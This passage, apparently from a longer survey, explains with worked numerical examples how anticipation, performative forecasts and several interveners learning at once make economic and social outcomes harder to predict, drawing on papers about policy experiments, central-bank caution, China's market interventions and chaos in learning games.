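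In one model, firms invest under a cap on pollution. Industries differ in how much they would gain from a looser cap, and the government does not know these gains. It loosens the cap for a while, observes how much investment rises in each industry, and then chooses a permanent cap. Each firm is too small to influence the result, so none tries to manipulate it. But the machines that firms buy outlast the experiment, so how much a firm invests now depends on the cap it expects later, which depends on what it thinks the government will learn.

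To illustrate their formulas with simple numbers, suppose there are two industries, each with a yearly benefit from the looser cap, b, that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Interest and depreciation together reduce the value of future benefits by 20 percent a year, and the experiment, which comes as a surprise, lasts a year on average. Larger benefits would bring more investment in polluting machinery, so the government, which wants to limit pollution, will keep the looser cap only if the average benefit is below 0.75. A firm knows its own industry's benefit but not the other's. If it expects the government to work out both, it believes the looser cap will become permanent with probability β, which is 1.5 − b, or 1 if b is below 0.5. The looser cap is then worth b(1 + 5β)/1.2 per unit of capital during the experiment and 5b if it is permanent.

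| Yearly benefit | Believed chance that the looser cap lasts | Value during the experiment | Value if permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.92 | 3.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.92 | 5.00 |

If investment rises in proportion to this value, the industries with benefits of 0.7 and 1.0 respond identically, although a permanent change would affect the second over 40 percent more than the first. Firms that would gain the most hold back because they know that industries like theirs make the government more likely to tighten the cap again. The government cannot infer the benefits from these responses, even though it chose the timing at random and measured everything correctly.

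The problem disappears if the government cannot change the cap afterwards, because all firms then share one belief about the future and respond in proportion to their benefits. It also disappears if the government distrusts the experiment and decides on other grounds. Chemla and Hennessy conclude that the evidence is contaminated if and only if the government is willing and able to use it.

A control group can help. Firms that stay under the strict cap have the same beliefs as the others in their industry, so subtracting their response removes the effect of those beliefs. In the example, the difference between the groups is b/1.2, or 0.58 for one industry and 0.83 for the other. This works only because investment in the example is proportional to value. Chemla and Hennessy show that this requires no fixed costs of investing, equal prices for buying and selling capital, and adjustment costs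 that grow with the square of investment. Under other conditions, beliefs also distort the comparison between treated and untreated firms. The published version, *Rational expectations and the paradox of policy-relevant natural experiments*, adds that measured effects can have the wrong sign.

This problem differs from Lucas's, in which relations estimated from past data fail after an unexpected change of rule. Here, the expectation of a change distorts what the government measures in the present. According to Chemla and Hennessy, an analyst who models the feedback correctly can often still infer the benefits, but has to know the government's aims and what firms believed beforehand. Experiments were supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary. The problem matters for decisions such as hiring, saving or training, but not for a trial of fertiliser on crops, since crops do not plan. It grows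 as governments tie policy more closely to evidence.

### When caution backfires

A central bank that is unsure what its policy does may follow Brainard's principle and respond less than fully. Dupraz and colleagues find that this goes wrong when the public sees it coming. In the simplest version of their model,

inflation = expected inflation + shock − φ × interest rate

where the interest rate is the real rate, measured from its normal level, and φ is its effect on inflation. Suppose the bank believes that φ is 1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5. These are the numbers for which Brainard's formula recommended closing four fifths of any gap.

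The inflation target is 2 percent, and everyone foresees a shock that will lower inflation by 1 point. If people went on expecting 2 percent, inflation would be heading for 1 percent. The bank would cut its rate by 0.8 points and accept inflation of 1.8 percent to avoid a larger, riskier cut. But people know how the bank behaves, so they expect 1.8 percent. Inflation is now heading for 0.8 percent, the bank cuts by 0.96 points, and inflation comes out at 1.76 percent. People foresee that too, and the process ends when they expect 1.75 percent. The bank then faces a gap of 1.25 points and closes four fifths of it by cutting its rate by 1 point.

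A bank that didn't worry about uncertainty would have made the same cut and hit its target. The cautious bank takes all the risk it wanted to avoid and misses its target by a quarter of a point. Dupraz and colleagues call this the cautiousness bias.

The miss does not itself make inflation harder to forecast, because everybody expects it. If φ varies as the bank fears, the error variance of inflation forecasts is 0.25 times the square of the rate change. The bank hoped to reduce this variance from 0.25 to 0.16 by making a smaller cut, but it ends up at 0.25. Anticipation therefore makes inflation miss its target by more, while leaving it no more predictable than under a bold policy.

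People set their expectations before an unforeseen shock hits, so caution works as Brainard said it would: the bank cuts by 0.8 and inflation is 1.8 percent. A bank that could commit in advance would therefore respond cautiously to unforeseen shocks and fully to all others. If the bank can't commit, Dupraz and colleagues suggest appointing a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than society does.

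The timing of the problem depends on how people learn. In a version of the model where they update their information only gradually, the bank can be cautious at first, but inflation expectations then sink and force it to cut rates further. In another version, firms look ahead when they set prices, and the effect is immediate. If a shock keeps 95 percent of its size each quarter and the bank wants to make only 75 percent of the full response, the formula for that version implies that it will actually make about 98 percent, assuming a discount factor of 0.99. Both versions assume that the public predicts the bank correctly. If the public paid less attention, the bank would have more room for caution.

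In *Managing Expectations without Rational Expectations*, Angeletos and Sastry (2019) ask what a policymaker should commit to when people misjudge how others will behave. It can commit to a path for its instrument, such as the interest rate, or to a target for the outcome, such as output. The outcome target is better if and only if the feedback from people's behaviour to the economy as a whole is strong enough. When feedback is strong, much depends on how well people predict each other's reactions, and a credible outcome target spares them some of that work. The best announcement for an intervener therefore depends on which mistakes people would otherwise make.

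### Forecasts that change what they are about

People react to published forecasts as well as to policy. If a poll shows a candidate losing, some supporters may stay home and others may make a special effort to vote. Because publishing a forecast can change the result, it might seem that a public forecast could be right only by luck.

Two papers from 1954 showed that a published forecast can come true even when people react to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*. Let R(f) be the result when the forecaster publishes f. The forecast comes true if R(f) = f, in which case f is called a fixed point of R.

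Suppose a candidate would receive 45 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that sympathy for the underdog adds 0.2 points for every point by which the published figure falls short of 50. Then

R(f) = 45 + 0.2 × (50 − f)

If a pollster publishes a forecast that a candidate will get 45 percent of the vote, voters react to it and the candidate gets 46 percent. The pollster can account for this reaction by publishing 45.83 percent, which is the share the candidate then gets. The pollster has to know how voters react to find this number, but publishing the forecast does not make it less accurate.

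A vote share lies between 0 and 100, so the result cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100. As the forecast rises from 0 to 100, the result therefore goes from being at or above the forecast to being at or below it. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump, the two must be equal at some forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion for forecasts of several quantities at once.

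Continuity is a reasonable assumption when many people react to a forecast, each at a slightly different point. It can fail when a single intervener reads the forecast. Suppose the price of grain will be 105 if the government sells from its reserve and 115 if it doesn't, and the government sells whenever the published forecast is above 110. Any forecast above 110 then leads to a price of 105, and any other forecast leads to a price of 115, so no published forecast can be right. If the government instead increased its sales gradually as the forecast rose from 100 to 120, lowering the price by half a point for each additional point, a forecast of 110 would come true. A government that intervenes gradually is therefore easier to forecast in public than one that waits for a threshold.

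There can also be more than one fixed point. When people follow the crowd, a forecast that a bank will fail may come true if it is published, but so may a forecast that it will survive. The forecaster then partly chooses the outcome, so a correct forecast is little evidence that the forecaster understands the bank.

Even when exactly one correct forecast exists, a forecaster who does not know R may fail to find it. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt study this problem for machine learning, where developers often retrain a model on data that its earlier predictions influenced. They call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts, and a model stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back.

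In the election example, a pollster could retrain by publishing the last result as the next forecast. Starting from a forecast of 45, the results are 46, 45.8 and 45.84, and they soon settle at the correct forecast. If each point of shortfall brought 1.2 extra points instead of 0.2, a correct forecast would still exist, at 47.73. But starting from 45, the results would be 51, 43.8 and 52.44, and the error would grow by a fifth each time. The pollster overcorrects, much like the delayed controllers whose gain was too high.

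Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β

ε is the most that the distribution of outcomes can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. γ measures how sharply the average penalty for errors curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how fast the slope of the penalty can change as the outcome or the model changes. For half the squared error, γ and β are both 1, so the conditions require people to react by less than one point for each one-point change in the forecast. These conditions are sufficient, and the theorem covers a single predictor whose effect on outcomes follows a fixed pattern.

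Once retraining settles in the election example, the remaining error comes only from chance, as it would if no voter had read the forecast. Performativity therefore causes lasting forecast errors mainly when responses are discontinuous, too strong, or still changing. In other cases, a stable model may not be the most accurate one. A forecaster might do better by publishing predictions that push people towards more predictable behaviour, but would then be an intervener too.

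### A government that trades against uninformed investors

A share price is partly a public forecast of a firm's earnings, and both governments and investors act on it. *China's Model of Managing the Financial System* (Brunnermeier, Sockin and Xiong, 2021) models a government that trades in a market to calm it, and includes both policy noise and people who anticipate the government's actions.

The market in Brunnermeier and colleagues' model contains noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the value of the firm. These traders represent China's inexperienced small investors. In 2007, accounts holding less than 1 million yuan made up 73.6 percent of trading volume on the Shenzhen exchange. Professional investors in the model trade against the noise traders, but they hold shares for only one period, so they care about the price at which they can sell in the next.

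Noise trading gives the government a reason to step in. When noise traders move the price more, holding the share becomes riskier, and professional investors demand a larger reward for trading against them. The price then has to move further before they will do so, which makes the share riskier still. In a version of the model where everyone can observe the firm's fundamentals, meaning the lasting part of its earnings, the paper's parameter values give a return variance of 0.95 with no noise trading, 1.26 when the variance of noise trading is 0.2, and 1.90 when it is about 0.27. Beyond that point, investors will not trade against the noise at any price and the market breaks down.

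The government leans against the noise traders by offsetting a fraction g of their orders. Its trading also contains errors of its own, which Brunnermeier and colleagues attribute to lobbying, behavioural biases and poor information. They assume that these errors grow in proportion to the intervention and that the government cannot correct them, because they arise within its own system. With the error variance used in their main examples, the noise that still reaches the market is

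(1 − g)² + 2g²

times the original amount. The best choice is g = 1/3, which leaves two thirds of the noise. At g = 2/3, the government's errors have replaced everything that it removed, and above that it makes the market worse.

### Why investors study the government instead of the firm

In the full model, nobody can observe fundamentals or noise trading directly. Before trading, each investor can pay attention to either next period's fundamentals or next period's error in the government's trading, but not both. Investors need to predict the price at which they will sell, so they choose whichever reduces uncertainty about their return more.

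When the government trades little, its errors hardly affect the resale price, so investors study the firm. Their trades make the price reflect what they learn, as in standard models of markets. Brunnermeier and colleagues call this a fundamental-centric equilibrium. When the government trades heavily, its errors become a major cause of price movements, and investors earn more by predicting the government. In the extreme case, which the paper calls a government-centric equilibrium, all investors do this, and the price contains no private information about the firm. The price also reflects the government's next error before the government makes it, because investors trade on what they expect.

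With the paper's parameters, a government-centric equilibrium becomes possible once the government offsets more than 22% of the noise trading it perceives. Between 22% and 40%, both equilibria are possible because today's investors sell to tomorrow's. If tomorrow's investors study the firm, tomorrow's price will reflect its fundamentals, and since fundamentals persist, today's investors have reason to study them too. If tomorrow's investors study the government instead, the resale price will reflect fundamentals less, and today's investors will have less reason to learn about them. Either pattern can therefore sustain itself, so a forecaster who knew the government's rule perfectly would still have to find out which equilibrium the market was in. The model avoids this difficulty by assuming that the government can select the equilibrium it prefers.

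### Calmer markets with less informative prices

When investors switch to studying the government, returns become less volatile even if the government trades no more than before. In the fundamental-centric equilibrium, investors have private views about the firm and often trade against the government. In the government-centric equilibrium, they estimate current noise trading from the same public information the government uses, so they tend to trade in the same direction as the government and reinforce its efforts.

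At the same time, the gap between the share price and the firm's fundamental value becomes more variable, and can vary more than it would without intervention. A government that looked only at volatility would consider the intervention a success, even though the price had become a worse guide to the firm's value.

The paper defines volatility as the variance of the next return given public information, which is the variance of the error in forecasting that return. Heavy intervention therefore makes short-term returns easier for outsiders to predict from public information, but it also makes it harder for them to judge the firm from its share price. The model supports the claim that an intervention that reduces volatility can make a system harder to predict, but only for people who rely on prices to learn about something else.

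The amount of noise trading needed to trigger the switch depends on the government's objective. In an earlier version of the paper, Brunnermeier, Sockin and Xiong (2020) found that a government that aims only for low volatility moves the market into the government-centric equilibrium once the variance of noise trading reaches about 0.05, while one that aims for informative prices does so only at about 0.33. Between 0.27 and 0.33, the latter government even intervenes less as noise trading increases, to keep investors studying the firm.

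Brunnermeier, Sockin and Xiong (2022), published in *The Review of Economic Studies*, find that the best policy for society can be so intensive that all investors study policy noise instead of fundamentals, even though this makes prices less informative. The 2021 manuscript explains the calculation, which includes the welfare of investors, noise traders, taxpayers who bear the government's trading gains and losses, and entrepreneurs who use share prices to decide what to invest in. Calmer returns reduce the risk that noise traders and taxpayers bear, but less informative prices lead entrepreneurs to invest less well. In the paper's example, heavy intervention becomes the better policy when the variance of noise trading reaches about 0.13. This threshold is lower if entrepreneurs' projects depend so much on their own particular risks that share prices give them little information.

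A government may fail to keep investors focused on firms even if it wants to. It could promise to intervene only moderately, but once investors had studied the firm, it would be tempted to trade more heavily against the noise. Investors who foresaw this would study the government from the start. As with the cautious central bank, people respond to what the intervener will want to do when the time comes, even if it announced good intentions beforehand.

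The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Brunnermeier and colleagues cite work that links the Chinese state's share purchases in 2015 to less informative prices, and a study in which Chinese fund managers who correctly anticipated changes in monetary policy earned better returns. They acknowledge that nobody has directly observed how investors divide their attention between firms and the government. The sharp switch also depends partly on the assumption that an investor can study only one of the two. Brunnermeier and colleagues conjecture that investors who could study both would still devote too much attention to a government that aimed for low volatility.

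In the model, the government does not know its trading errors in advance, so it cannot publish them. If it could, investors would have no reason to study them and would go back to studying the firm. A government may still have other information to publish. The economist Christoph Siemroth finds that policymakers whose objectives have a large impact on asset values should publish what they know before they trade, because this makes prices more informative. In other cases, he finds, silence can be optimal.

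## Game and learning models: several interveners at once

In Brunnermeier and colleagues' model, only the government tries to calm the market. Often several governments, central banks or large firms try to steer the same market, and the best action for each depends on what the others do. Even when they all want the same outcome, they can make it more volatile because none of them allows for the others' corrections. Learning from their mistakes can also keep the outcome from settling.

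### Several governments with one goal

Suppose several governments hold grain reserves, and all of them want the price near its usual level. The variances are as before: 9 for the harvest effect a, 1 for the weather effect b and 4 for the survey error n. Each government runs its own survey, and the survey errors are independent of one another. Each believes that it acts alone, so it cancels 9/13 of whatever its survey shows. With m governments, the outcome is

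(1 − 9m/13)a − (9/13)(n₁ + … + nₘ) + b

and its volatility is

9(1 − 9m/13)² + 4m(9/13)² + 1

The first term is what remains of the harvest effect, the second comes from the survey errors, and the third is the weather. Two governments together offset 18/13 of the harvest effect, so a harvest that would have raised the price now lowers it by 5/13 of that amount. With three governments, the remaining effect is −14/13 of the original, which is larger and has the opposite sign.

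| Governments | Share of its survey figure that each cancels | Volatility | Error variance of merchants who know the harvest and every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | 1 |
| One | 9/13 | 3.77 | 2.92 |
| Two, unaware of each other | 9/13 | 6.17 | 4.83 |
| Three, unaware of each other | 9/13 | 17.19 | 6.75 |
| Three, aware of each other | 9/31 | 2.16 | 2.01 |

Merchants who make the governments' mistake, and allow for only one of the three, have an error variance of 24.01.

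In the last row, each government knows about the other two and expects them to use the same gain as it does. If that gain is g, volatility is 9(1 − 3g)² + 12g² + 1. This is lowest when 54(1 − 3g) = 24g, which gives g = 9/31. Together the governments then cancel 27/31 of the harvest effect, and none could improve the result by changing its own gain. They do as well as a single government that acted on the average of all three surveys, and therefore better than any one of them could alone.

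So adding interveners does not in itself cause the damage. The three governments that raise volatility to 17.19 agree completely about the goal, and each responds correctly to the situation it believes it is in, but they fail because each has a false belief about the others. Interveners who share a benign goal also need correct beliefs about who else is acting and how strongly.

### Correcting the mistake at the same time

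With three governments acting, one that kept records would eventually find that for every unit its survey showed, the price ended up 0.96 units on the other side of its usual level. It could fix this by lowering its gain by 0.96, from 0.69 to −0.27, if the other two carried on as before. But the other two find the same pattern and make the same correction. All three now push the price in the same direction as the harvest, and volatility rises to 30.97. After another round of full corrections, it rises to 57.40.

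If each government moves only halfway towards the gain that looks best from its records, volatility falls to 2.72 after one correction and 2.18 after two. If each moves a fraction s of the way, every round multiplies each gain's distance from 9/31 by 1 − 31s/13, so the gains settle if s is below about 0.84. Caution helps here because the other governments are correcting the same error at the same time, whereas it backfired for Dupraz and colleagues' central bank because the public anticipated it.

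### Two late controllers

Delay causes a similar problem even when every measurement is perfect. In the earlier example of control acting one period late, the swings grew once the total gain exceeded 1. Two controllers with gains of 0.6 are therefore each stable alone but unstable together, because their total gain is 1.2. Each period, the size of the swings is multiplied by 0.77 with one controller and by 1.10 with two. If the deviation is 10 in each of the first two periods, its next five values with one controller are 4, −2, −4.4, −3.2 and −0.6. With two controllers they are −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2 and 19.1, and the deviation later reaches −25.5.

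Suppose a new shock with variance 1 also arrives each period. For a forecaster who knows the rules, the error variance ten periods ahead is 10 with no controller, 2.55 with one and 18.46 with two. Two controllers therefore make the system harder to predict than none. If each halved its gain to 0.3, the pair would perform exactly like one controller with a gain of 0.6, but a controller that does not know about the other has no reason to do so.

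### The El Farol problem

The governments in the grain market could all hold the same correct belief about one another, but in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1994) described a situation in which people cannot all hold the same correct forecast. Suppose 100 people would each enjoy going to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, on a Thursday night if fewer than 60 came, and would otherwise rather stay at home. If they all expect a crowd, nobody goes, and if they all expect space, everybody goes. Any definite forecast they share is therefore wrong, just as no public forecast could come true when a government sold grain at a threshold.

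Arthur gave each person several rules of thumb for predicting attendance, such as repeating last week's figure or averaging the last month's. Each person acts on whichever of their rules has been most accurate lately. Futility Closet's *The Bar Problem* (2022) quotes his explanation of why the predictions do not drift to one side of 60. If 70 percent of the predictions were above 60 for a while, only about 30 people would come. Rules that predicted about 30 would then look good, and people would drop the others. According to Arthur's working paper *Inductive Reasoning, Bounded Rationality and the Bar Problem* (1994), individual beliefs never settle, but together form an "ecology" that converges to an equilibrium pattern.

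Average attendance settles at the equilibrium level. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) describe this convergence as one of the most robust findings about the problem, while the size of the fluctuations depends heavily on the model's settings. For comparison, in the only equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, each person goes with a probability of about 60 percent. If they decide independently, attendance has a variance of 24, so a forecaster who knows all this can predict the yearly average very well but typically misses next Thursday's figure by about five people.

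### When interveners want opposite things

When two interveners have opposed goals, each gains from being hard to predict, whereas the bar-goers want to avoid one another but don't gain specifically from one another's wrong forecasts. The simplest example is matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If the first player shows heads 70 percent of the time, a second player who notices can win 70 percent of the rounds by always showing tails. Only an even chance of heads and tails leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* states that choosing at random with equal odds is also the only strategy sure to avoid exploitation in rock-paper-scissors, and that people are poor at producing random behaviour.

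The economist Oskar Morgenstern used a Sherlock Holmes story in 1928 to show what this means for forecasting. Holmes is fleeing Professor Moriarty on a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent. The train stops once, at Canterbury. If Holmes expects Moriarty to go to Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can foresee that and stop at Canterbury too, in which case Holmes should stay on the train, and so on without end. Better foresight on both sides does not help, because each man has a reason to falsify whatever the other predicts.

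Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann solved the problem in their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They gave Moriarty 100 points for catching Holmes at either station, −50 if Holmes reached Dover while Moriarty waited at Canterbury, and 0 if Holmes got off at Canterbury while Moriarty went on to Dover. Suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability q. He can expect 150q − 50 points if Holmes goes to Dover and 100 − 100q if Holmes gets off at Canterbury. Holmes cannot exploit Moriarty's choice if these are equal, which happens when q = 0.6. By the same reasoning, Holmes goes to Dover with probability 0.4. They meet with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

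Even a bystander who understands the game perfectly can therefore predict whether Holmes escapes only slightly better than a coin toss would. The error variance of the forecast is 0.48 × 0.52, or almost exactly 0.25, which is the maximum for a yes-or-no event whose probability the forecaster knows.

Two well-meaning governments can have reason to hide their plans from each other. One may want cheap grain for its cities while the other wants high prices for its farmers, and each may do better if the other cannot foresee its next trade. The resulting policy noise is deliberate, unlike the noise caused by survey errors. Asking the governments to announce their actions would not work, because whichever announced first would lose by it.

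### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out what the players should do, but real players have to learn it. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) simulated two players who learn rock-paper-scissors by reinforcement, playing a move more often when it has worked well. In their equations, the frequency of a move grows at a rate equal to its average payoff against the opponent's current mix of moves, minus the player's average payoff over all moves. The strategies change smoothly and without random noise.

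Sato and colleagues varied what happens in a tie. If a tie is worth nothing to either player, the frequencies of their moves cycle regularly and never approach the equilibrium of one third each. If one player gains ε from a tie and the other loses ε, some of the cycles become chaotic. Of the five starting points listed in the paper, three led to chaos when ε was 0.25 and four did when it was 0.5. A path counted as chaotic if its largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby paths separate, was positive. The highest value was about 0.062 per unit of time, so a small error in measuring the players' strategies would grow tenfold in about 37 units. Regular and chaotic paths lie so close together that an observer cannot tell beforehand which kind a given starting point will produce.

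Because the rules are deterministic, chaos mainly harms long-range forecasts of how the players will behave. At equilibrium, nobody can predict the next move with more than one-in-three accuracy. During chaotic learning, an observer who knows that a player currently favours rock can do better, but has trouble predicting which move the player will favour much later.

Sato and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at equilibrium or in chaos. They reason that regular patterns of play should not last, because an opponent who could extrapolate a pattern would exploit it. However, their simulated players do not extrapolate, and more intelligent players might find a different solution.

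### Complicated games and more players

Rock-paper-scissors might be a special case, so Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated games at random. Two players each choose among 50 moves, with payoffs drawn from a normal distribution and then held fixed. Each player keeps a score Q for every move and updates it by

Q(t+1) = (1 − α)Q(t) + payoff

Players score every move by how well it would have done on average against the opponent's current strategy, so chance does not affect the learning. The probability of choosing a move is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the move's score. Economists call this family of rules experience-weighted attraction. Players forget past payoffs at a rate α. With α = 0.01, a payoff keeps 37 percent of its weight after 100 rounds. β measures how strongly players respond to the scores. With β = 0.01, a lead of 100 points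 makes a move 2.7 times as likely as another move.

The outcome depends mainly on the ratio α/β and on the correlation between the players' payoffs. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) describe three regimes.

| Payoffs | Players forget quickly or respond weakly (large α/β) | Players remember for long or respond strongly (small α/β) |
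|---|---|---|
| One player's gain tends to be the other's loss | One stable outcome | Mostly chaos |
| Players tend to gain together | One stable outcome | Many stable outcomes |

When payoffs are almost unrelated, strategies often go round in repeating cycles near the boundary between the regimes.

In Galla and Farmer's chaotic regime, a player could choose a move often for a while and then almost never, with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². The players' total payoff also alternated between calm periods and bursts of large changes, much as prices do in financial markets. This resemblance suggests that markets may work similarly, but other market models also produce such bursts.

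Some of this complex behaviour remains predictable. If the strategies follow a repeating cycle or a simple chaotic pattern, an observer can find similar moments in the past and see what happened next. If the pattern has many independent directions of movement, close matches are too rare for any realistic record to contain enough of them. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games therefore cannot be learned by any method that relies on past data.

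When there are more players, the strategies are less likely to settle. For unrelated payoffs and a very large number of moves, Sanders and colleagues derive the condition for a stable outcome with p players as

α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where e is about 2.718 and payoffs are scaled to the size of the game. The threshold is 1.65 for two players, 2.33 for three and 4.95 for ten. In games where one side's gain is exactly the others' loss, two players settle if they forget at all, but three or more may not. As the number of players goes to infinity, the unstable region takes over every game with conflicting payoffs.

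The formula marks where an outcome stops being stable, but it doesn't show that chaos follows. For that, Sanders and colleagues rely on simulations, which covered only two to five players. With five players, the computer could handle just four moves each. Even in the stable region, individual moves can be hard to predict, because players who forget very quickly or barely respond to payoffs settle into constant strategies of choosing almost at random.

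Pooled results from laboratory games suggest that people learn with an α/β of about 0.03, which Galla and Farmer say could put them in or near the chaotic regime. But the ratio depends on the units used to measure payoffs, it varied considerably between games, and those games offered only a few moves. Real games also have structure that random payoffs lack. For instance, a market in which everyone gains from a stable currency belongs in the second row of the table. A forecaster of such a market has to find out which of many stable outcomes the players will reach, and can predict well once they have reached it.

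### Several predictors of one outcome

Perdomo and colleagues studied a single forecaster whose predictions change the outcome. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, extend this to several, such as hedge funds that forecast a price and move it by trading on their forecasts. Each predictor i has an influence λᵢ, which might represent a fund's capital, and the outcome is

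y = (θ⁰ − λ₁θ¹ − … − λₙθⁿ)·x + noise

Here x is the data that everyone sees, θⁱ is the weights that predictor i puts on it, and θ⁰ is how the outcome would depend on the data if nobody made predictions. The minus signs mean that predictions push the outcome the other way, as at El Farol. After each round, every predictor shifts weight towards the data that would have reduced its error, and the learning rate η sets the size of the shift.

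Piliouras and Yu prove that, under some technical conditions, the predictors converge to a stable and optimal set of weights if they learn slowly enough. They also prove that, for any fixed learning rate, chaos appears once the collective influence L, the sum of all the λᵢ, is large enough. The proof of chaos covers two pieces of data and predictors that share one learning rate and start with identical weights.

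In their numerical example, each predictor's weight p on the first piece of data changes according to

p(t+1) = p(t) / [p(t) + (1 − p(t))e^(u(p(t) − 0.7))], with u = 20η(1 + L)

The optimal weight is 0.7. Near that point, each round multiplies the distance from it by 1 − 0.21u, so the weights settle only if u is below about 9.5. If η is 0.05 and each predictor has an influence of 1, the weights settle with eight predictors, where u is 9, but not with nine, where u is 10, even though no predictor learns faster or trades more. With L = 14, the case that Piliouras and Yu simulate, u is 15, and a weight that starts at 0.20 moves to 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47. The behaviour stayed chaotic when Piliouras and Yu added noise to what the predictors learned from. At L = 14, the weights would settle again if learning slowed enough to bring η below about 0.032.

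The number of predictors matters here only because it affects their total influence. One very large fund could cause the same instability as fifteen small ones, and fifteen funds with little capital might cause none.

The theorem establishes Li–Yorke chaos, which means that for an uncountable set of starting points, any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then move apart again. This guarantees complicated behaviour from some starting points, but not from most. Others may still lead to a simple cycle that a forecaster could learn.

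### Chaos among agents whose interests agree

Chaos can also arise without conflict. Bielawski and colleagues study a large population choosing between two options that get worse as more people use them, like drivers choosing between two roads. The drivers' interests are closely aligned, since they all lose when one road is overcrowded. The equilibrium is also the best outcome for society. Groups of drivers start with different habits and learn at different speeds.

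If every group learns slowly, traffic converges to an equilibrium. Bielawski and colleagues prove that traffic becomes chaotic in the Li–Yorke sense if every group learns fast enough and the roads differ in how quickly they fill up. Too many drivers react to yesterday's jam by switching roads, much as the three governments corrected their gains all at once. In the paper's examples, the resulting swings raise travel times above the equilibrium level. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, players' average payoff under chaos equals the equilibrium payoff.

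Even then, each road's share of traffic, averaged over time, converges to its equilibrium value. In one simulation with 999 groups, the average travel time on each road settled quickly while the groups' daily choices looked erratic. These averages could help an engineer decide how wide to build a road, but they would not help a driver predict tomorrow's traffic.

### Learning that settles and populations that can be steered

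In *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems*, Crutchfield (2020) argues that intelligent agents who anticipate one another start to "chase" each other's changing strategies, and concludes that "dynamical instability is inherent to collectives of adaptive agents". The models do not support so broad a claim, because slow learners converge in the models of Piliouras and Yu and of Bielawski and colleagues, and forgetful learners converge in random games.

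Other learning rules have more general guarantees. Bielawski and colleagues report that in traffic games with very many small drivers, a large class of rules keeps behaviour close to equilibrium in almost every round. These rules ensure that, in the long run, a learner does about as well as it would have done by sticking to its best single option. However, the guarantee holds in all circumstances only if learners reduce their learning rate towards zero. That suits a road network that never changes, but an intervener in an economy has a reason to keep its learning rate up, because one that has almost stopped learning will respond too slowly to a new situation.

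Populations that never settle may still be predictable for a while. In *Predictability, Risk and Online Management in a Complex System of Adaptive Agents*, Smith and Johnson (2018) study a family of models, including El Farol and the Minority Game, in which agents try to be on the less crowded side. They find that the system is likely to stay within a corridor over the short term, and that the corridor's width changes as the system becomes more or less predictable.

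They introduce their method with two loaded dice. Die A adds −5, 3 or 8 to a running total, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Die B adds −10, −8 or 3, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The system rolls A after a positive result and B after a negative one, so anyone who saw the last result knows which die is next and how far to trust a forecast of the next change. The best forecast has an error variance of 22.2 when A is next and 31.2 when B is, compared with 33.2 for a forecaster who doesn't know which die is next.

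Smith and Johnson also find that a manager can steer the population away from a danger it has forecast by slightly changing the mix of agents, without stopping the system or knowing much about individual agents. This is evidence that some adaptive populations can be controlled, and such steering could make their outcomes easier to foresee. But the model has only one manager, and its agents choose actions based on past results without trying to guess what the manager will do. A second manager who saw the same danger and made the same change could overshoot, as the second grain reserve did.

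## Laboratory experiments with people and AI agents

Experiments with people can show how they behave when they react to one another, which simulations alone cannot do because simulated agents learn in whatever way their programmer chose. Researchers can also repeat an experiment several times from the same starting conditions and measure how much the results differ, which nobody can do with a real economy.

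### Choosing songs in parallel worlds

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) measured unpredictability this way in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website where 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site for American teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download them for free. One fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. In each of two experiments, the researchers divided the others at random into eight "worlds" of about 700 people. These participants also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero.

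The worlds had the same songs and the same kind of participants. Apart from chance differences in who joined which world, their results could diverge only because early choices influenced later ones. The paper defines the unpredictability of song i as

uᵢ = the average of |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| over all pairs of worlds j and k

where mᵢⱼ is the song's share of all downloads in world j. The average over the 48 songs gives the unpredictability of the whole market. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly split the people who saw no counts into two random halves and measured how far the halves differed.

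This measure is closely related to forecast error variance. If the shares in two worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, half their average squared difference equals the variance of the share. A forecaster who knows everything about the songs and the population, but has not seen any downloads, cannot have a mean squared error below that variance. The paper uses absolute rather than squared differences, but they reflect the same limit.

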